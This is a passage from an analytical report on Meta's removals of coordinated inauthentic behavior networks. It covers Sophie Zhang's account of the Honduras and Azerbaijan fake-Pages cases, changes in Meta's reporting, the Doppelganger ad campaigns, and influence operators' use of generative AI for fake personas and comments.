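The count also gives every network the same weight, whatever its size. In August 2026 Meta reported removing a network of 1,263 accounts and Pages run by an Israeli firm, which it believed was working for several clients, and a Russian network of ten that targeted Hungary's national election. Size is not a reliable guide to harm either, since the Russian network had about 15,200 Page followers and spent around $1,400 on advertising before the vote.

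Investigators have to decide where one network ends and another begins. All three Iranian networks removed in October 2019 had links to those removed in August 2018, and one also had links to the May 2019 takedown. Facebook announced them as three separate networks. That was reasonable because they had different audiences, but an operator who keeps coming back can add to the number of networks removed several times.

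Meta's later totals also don't all count the same things. *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) put the number of influence operations reported since 2017 at more than 150, including 52 networks removed in 2021. In December 2022 Meta gave a total of more than 200 in two places. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, used it for CIB networks alone. Meta's *Threat disruptions*, updated the same month, used it for a total that also included cyber espionage, brigading (coordinated harassment) and mass reporting, which means abusing Facebook's complaint tools to get someone else's posts removed.

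Only the CIB figure is comparable with Rosen's. It suggests the total roughly doubled in a little over two years. If there were more than 200 CIB networks alone, the broader total must have been higher, so the wording on the page was accurate but not very informative.

These totals, together with the 50 that Rosen and his co-signatories reported for the year to October 2019, suggest a fairly steady rate of about 50 networks a year. This could mean that the threat was stable or, equally, that 50 was about as many as Facebook's investigators could handle.

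Only about a third of the 200 networks aimed solely at foreign audiences, according to Nimmo and Agranovich. Gleicher told reporters, in remarks quoted by The Record, that most operations had domestic targets, although public attention focused on foreign interference. Rosen had presented the removal of 100 networks as part of the defence against election interference. If the proportion was similar in 2020, only about 33 of those networks aimed solely at foreign audiences.

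### How the reports changed, and who signed them

At first, Facebook published a separate post for each takedown or group of takedowns. Meta's list shows monthly CIB reports starting in March 2020 and quarterly threat reports starting in April 2022. The quarterly reports continued until May 2025. That August, Meta announced a new format, and in December it published one report covering two quarters. It has published half-yearly reports since March 2026.

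The titles of the new reports can mislead. The report for the first half of 2026 covers CIB networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025, and the report for the second half mainly covers the first half of 2026. Meta can therefore take several months to disclose an operation it has removed, whereas in 2019 Facebook often announced a takedown on the same day. The reports now also cover scams, drug cartels, terrorist groups and spyware companies, but Meta aims to be comprehensive only about CIB. For example, about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that one operation mass-produced in Pakistan appear under fraud and are not counted as a CIB network.

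Few of these reports have Rosen's name on them. In May 2023 he signed the overview of Meta's security work and the introduction to the first-quarter enforcement figures, *Integrity and Transparency Reports, First Quarter 2023* (Rosen, 2023). Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) wrote the threat report, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023*. Ben Nimmo led Meta's threat intelligence work at the time. The March 2026 report has no named author and appeared while Rosen was still CISO. The August report may have come out after he had handed over to Keren.

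### The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan

In its March 2026 report, Meta said it had removed 367 Facebook accounts, 3 Pages and 360 Instagram accounts that targeted Azerbaijan. It attributed them to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany, and wrote that they were trying to destabilise the country, promote Iran's regional interests and weaken Western influence. In a shorter summary, Meta mistakenly described Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany as the targets. *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026) reported the figures to readers in Azerbaijan.

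The operators gave their personas schools, professions and relationship statuses. Some spoke Russian and claimed to belong to the Azerbaijani diaspora in Moscow. They tried to spread their messages by commenting on posts from well-known news organisations such as the BBC, which let them reach readers without building their own audience. The follower counts, about 4,000 for the Pages and 34,000 for the Instagram accounts, don't include people who saw only the comments. The network spent around $400 on advertising.

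It was active for about three years, from 2022 until Meta removed it in late 2025. The Iranian network aimed at the United States, disclosed in the same report, lasted only a few months on Meta's services. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) had already described how the company removed a smaller Iranian operation, with 60 accounts and Pages, aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. The larger network was running at the time and stayed up for at least another four months.

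## How complete were the takedowns, according to outsiders and a former employee?

The most detailed criticism of Facebook's takedowns came from Sophie Zhang, who joined the company in January 2018 as a data scientist on its fake engagement team. The team dealt with likes, comments and follows from inauthentic sources, most of which had nothing to do with politics. Zhang told British parliamentarians that she looked for political cases in her spare time (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Facebook fired her in 2020. She agreed in an Associated Press interview that she had been underperforming at her official job, and said that leadership had known about the other work (Ortutay, *Facebook whistleblower*, 2021).

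On her last day she posted a long memo on Facebook's internal forum, and BuzzFeed News reported on it that September. The Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021) later drew on extensive internal documents about cases staff had found.

### Honduras and the Pages loophole

About six months after she started, Zhang noticed that posts by Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, were getting many fake likes. *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Shares Her Story* (Popovich, 2021), which summarises the newspaper's account, reported that Hernández received 90 percent of the fake political engagement that Facebook knew of in Honduras in August 2018. Much of it came from Pages with names, profile pictures and job titles that made them look like people. One person ran hundreds of these Pages, as well as the official Pages of Hernández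 and his late sister, who had been communications minister.

Facebook required people to use real names on personal accounts and limited how many profiles one user could run. It set no comparable limit on Pages, although a Page can like, share and comment much as a person can. Suppose a government employee with one genuine account creates 300 Pages, gives each a human name and a stock photograph, and uses them all to comment under a journalist's post. The journalist sees what look like 300 angry citizens, but Facebook's software may find no fake account to disable. The Pages would also be missing from the company's fake-account totals and prevalence estimate, which count only accounts.

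The loophole also made it harder to apply the rule against CIB, which Facebook had built around fake accounts. According to Popovich, the company at first resisted calling the Honduran activity CIB.

Zhang raised the case with her managers, the threat intelligence team and several integrity teams. She told Ortutay that everyone agreed the activity was bad but could not agree on whose job it was to deal with it. A manager on the civic integrity team wrote to her, "I don't think Honduras is big on people's minds here". In March 2019 she posted in a group for election staff that Facebook was knowingly letting the activity continue. Investigators confirmed her suspicions in June, and in July Facebook announced that it had removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages.

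Zhang told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook took nine months to start investigating and eleven and a half to remove the network, which came back immediately.

### Azerbaijan

Facebook took longer to act in Azerbaijan, where Zhang found in 2019 that the ruling party was using thousands of inauthentic Pages and accounts to harass the opposition. The Verge's *A Facebook loophole is allowing politicians around the world to fake support* put the delay at 14 months. In October 2020 Facebook removed 589 Facebook accounts, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts that it linked to the party or its youth branch, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes—for years* (2021). That is 13 Pages for every Facebook account, compared with about eight in Honduras, so the loophole was central to both operations.

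The harassment apparently continued. In February 2021, the independent news site Meydan TV invited applications to a programme for Azerbaijani content creators, and its post drew hundreds of negative comments, mostly from Pages posing as people. In March, another outlet, Mikroskop Media, posted about Azerbaijan's COVID-19 vaccinations and received more than 1,600 comments, again mostly from inauthentic Pages.

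The Global Voices article's author founded Azerbaijan Internet Watch, the group that documented these cases, and had been interviewed for the newspaper investigation, so the article is not fully independent of the group or the investigation. Readers of the comments could see that a Page had a person's name and a stock photograph, but not who controlled it. The comments are therefore good evidence that the loophole was still open, but weaker evidence that the ruling party was still using it.

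### Rosen's replies

Zhang said she had personally briefed Rosen on Honduras. She said people at Facebook generally agreed that the situation was terrible, but not that it deserved more priority. According to her, no one, including Rosen, told her to stop until around the end of 2019, when the company ordered her to drop the political work or lose her job.

The Guardian's investigation made public messages that Rosen sent Zhang in 2019. He wrote that Facebook should start with "top countries, top priority areas", and he called the Honduran network's return a "bummer". The messages support Zhang's account that he knew about the problem and thought other work should come first.

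Rosen defended that choice in September 2020 in a Twitter reply to Ryan Mac, one of the BuzzFeed reporters. Gadgets 360 quoted him as saying that Zhang had described "fake likes, which we routinely remove using automated detection". He wrote that Facebook prioritised the most urgent and harmful threats, and that "Fake likes is not one of them."

This may fairly describe one case in the memo, in which more than a thousand actors used fake likes to try to influence the February 2020 elections in Delhi. Facebook had removed that network without announcing it. But it does not describe the Honduran case well, since Facebook itself had announced that as coordinated inauthentic behavior 14 months before Rosen's tweet. The month after the tweet, Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network under the same policy, and those Pages had been leaving abusive comments as well as likes.

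Fake likes can also do more harm than Rosen implied. Nayantara Ranganathan, who researches technology and politics, replied to him that the number of likes often determines how visible a post is and how legitimate it looks. Zhang compared fake supporters to the crowds that communist governments in Eastern Europe used to bus in for speeches. Those governments needed 100,000 real people to fill a square, but a small group can pretend to be that many online.

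### Was it reasonable to put small countries last?

Facebook told the Associated Press in 2021 that it had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the company removed only Russian and Iranian networks, but it doesn't explain why Facebook took almost a year to act in Honduras. Zhang compared Facebook's reply to being asked whether you washed the dishes yesterday and saying that you always prioritise clean dishes.

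Zhang herself set out part of a reasonable case for triage. Colleagues had told her that even a company with unlimited money could not multiply its investigators overnight, because new people take time to train. She believed this for a while, but later decided that Facebook would have tried harder to keep its integrity staff if it had thought the work important.

False alarms also took up investigators' time. Before Britain's 2019 election, Facebook asked Zhang about six times to look into "Boris bots", supposedly fake accounts praising the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The accounts belonged to real Britons pretending to be bots as a joke. She also investigated an American Page that people suspected of being Russian because it sometimes replied to critics in Russian. A man in North Carolina ran it to alarm his political opponents. Outsiders who see only public posts can easily make such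 mistakes, so Facebook could not assume that every accusation was correct.

In Honduras, however, a Facebook employee had found the activity herself, so the company was not dealing with an unverified complaint from outside. She described the activity as unsophisticated and said the person responsible was hardly hiding. Investigators still had to confirm who was behind it, but the search was largely over. A staff shortage could explain a delay of several weeks, but it is much harder to see how it explains the nine months that passed before anyone began investigating.

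Facebook also seems to have considered more than user numbers when deciding which countries to prioritise. The Guardian reviewed Facebook's handling of more than 30 cases in 25 countries and found that the company acted quickly on those affecting the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, but slowly or not at all in many poorer countries. Taiwan and Poland are not especially large markets, but both have powerful neighbours with an interest in their elections.

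The documents showed the newspaper when Facebook knew about a network and what it did next, information outsiders rarely have. But they cover only a selection of cases that employees had already detected, so they cannot show what proportion of all networks Facebook missed or how its average response compared across countries. Axios' *Governments around the globe find ways to abuse Facebook* (2020) made the broader charge that the platform was "ill-defended" in much of the world outside the United States and Europe.

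Facebook's reliance on tips made the imbalance worse. Zhang told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that most investigations began with a report from outside, such as from an intelligence agency, an opposition party or a charity. An outsider could threaten to take the story to the New York Times if Facebook did nothing. Azerbaijan's government would not report its own employees, and the country had few independent institutions to do so instead. The search tool that Facebook described in 2018 would not have helped much either, because it looked for Pages of foreign origin.

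Zhang also thought that Facebook's political relationships slowed it down. She said that the people who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with governments, and that fake accounts with no direct link to a politician were often easier to remove. She was only guessing that this explained the delay in Honduras. When the committee's chair suggested that Facebook might have wanted the extra activity on its site, she disagreed, because a few thousand fake accounts were a tiny fraction of the total.

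That same fraction shows a weakness in how Rosen ordered problems. If Facebook ranks them by their effect on worldwide figures, a government that deceives most of a small country will always rank near the bottom. Zhang recalled that Ali Karimli, an Azerbaijani opposition leader, thanked Facebook for giving the opposition a voice and said it should hire someone who spoke Azeri.

### How long networks survived

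The age of a network at removal also indicates what Facebook was missing, although, like the counts, it leaves out networks Facebook never found. In 2020 the company disclosed a network run by Iran's state broadcaster that had been active since at least 2011. Facebook was hardly looking for such operations for most of those nine years, so it is fairer to count from August 2018, when the company began removing Iranian networks in large numbers. The broadcaster's network outlasted that removal and the several that followed in 2019.

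The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that Meta disclosed in March 2026 had lasted about three years. In its August report, Meta described another network, also linked to Azerbaijanis in Iran, with 15 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 96 Instagram accounts. It was about a sixth the size of the earlier one but had far more followers, about 23,600 on its Pages and 77,200 on Instagram. Its operators built separate news brands for single subjects, such as religion or criticism of the European Union, and avoided openly pro-Iranian messages. They also kept spare accounts to replace any that Meta removed.

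### Doppelganger and the ads that ran

Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real news organisations, has survived repeated removals. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. By late 2024 the operators were submitting large numbers of crude ads to Facebook, each an image with a line of text and no link. Meta wrote in August 2026 that its software quickly blocks these ads, "typically before anyone sees them".

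The ads stopped in late January 2026 and returned in March, aimed at Hungary before its election. In late May the operators went back to France and Germany. Meanwhile, the people behind Doppelganger were also running smaller campaigns that worked differently:

- A Social Design Agency network of 21 accounts and Pages used ads to send people in the EU and Ukraine to websites posing as local media. It hid where the links led by passing readers through other sites and showing different material depending on their location. Meta had already reported both tricks in 2023 and 2024.
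- ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 elections. The network had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram.
- ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm ran opinion polls with leading questions, then advertised the results as if they were reliable statistics. In the United States the network planted favourable articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev on news sites that accept payment, and ran a survey to measure what Americans thought of him.

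Meta said that its pressure had forced the operators to keep changing and had made their campaigns worse. All of these networks had few followers, which is consistent with that claim. But Meta didn't publish how many Doppelganger ads it blocked or how many people saw, so outsiders can't check its claim about what "typically" happened. They can find ads that ran, but they need Meta's records to know how many it stopped. In one case, the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC exposed the invented research institute behind the polls in Moldova before Meta did.

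The same August report has better evidence about ads that got through. It describes four other networks that Meta linked to Russia, all of which bought ads on Meta's services.

| Main audience | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Page followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West and Central Africa | 38 | About 184,200 | About $21,400 |
| Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East, Africa | 41 | About 64,600 | About $27,600 |
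| Western countries, mainly France | 24 | About 200 | About $6,400 |
| Hungary | 10 | About 15,200 | About $1,400 |

Together they spent about $56,800. If a thousand views cost $5, that would buy roughly 11 million views, although the real price varies widely by country. Meta did not publish the number of views, and follower counts are a poor substitute because people can see an ad without following the Page behind it.

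The network with the largest Page audience got around Meta's rules on political advertising. Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, paid to promote patriotic but nonpolitical posts. Once people had followed the Pages, the operators showed them political material in unpaid posts. Software that checked only the ads would have detected little wrong with them.

### AI-made people and automated comments

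Generative AI has made it easier to create fake people for this kind of operation. Meta found some use of it in every covert network described in the August report. Such use was far less common a year earlier. Some operators generated only a profile photograph. Others created a whole person, with a biography, research articles and videos of the same invented face speaking to the camera. One likely AI-generated persona in the Armenian campaign was "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered honest opinions about Armenia.

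Some networks also used AI for routine work. The Israeli firm that ran the network of more than 1,200 accounts connected its automated accounts to an AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post. The firm wanted its main accounts to look popular so that Meta's systems would show their posts to more people. Another network, run by a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used language models to write original articles for fake local news sites under the names of invented journalists.

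Meta argued that its defences still work because they look mainly at behaviour and technical traces. This is plausible, since a language model can give a thousand accounts different writing styles but doesn't change which devices they share or when they all comment. Facebook's DEC system for catching fake accounts relied on the same principle.

The evidence Meta gave is weaker than the argument. Meta wrote that it had identified the networks in the report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. But its main example of a complete AI-made persona came from the fake International Burke Institute, which it found after a tip from OpenAI. Meta's own systems may have helped once investigators knew where to look, but the case still suggests that the most thoroughly invented people were not the easiest for Meta to find without help.

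Meta itself expects defending against covert operators to get harder. It described the defenders' advantage as real but probably temporary, and it had not yet seen the operators make extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks by themselves.

Zhang had suggested that Ofcom, the British regulator, test such defences by having experts post prohibited material on each platform under controlled conditions and count how much the company caught. Unlike Meta's reports, the test would start with a known total. If the experts posted 200 items and a platform removed 30, the detection rate would be 15 percent.

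Testing for covert networks would be harder, because a convincing fake network has to deceive real people, and a week-long test would reveal little about an operation that builds its audience over years. Zhang also recommended giving trusted researchers access to platform data, but warned of the privacy risk. A university researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected the Facebook data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later used.
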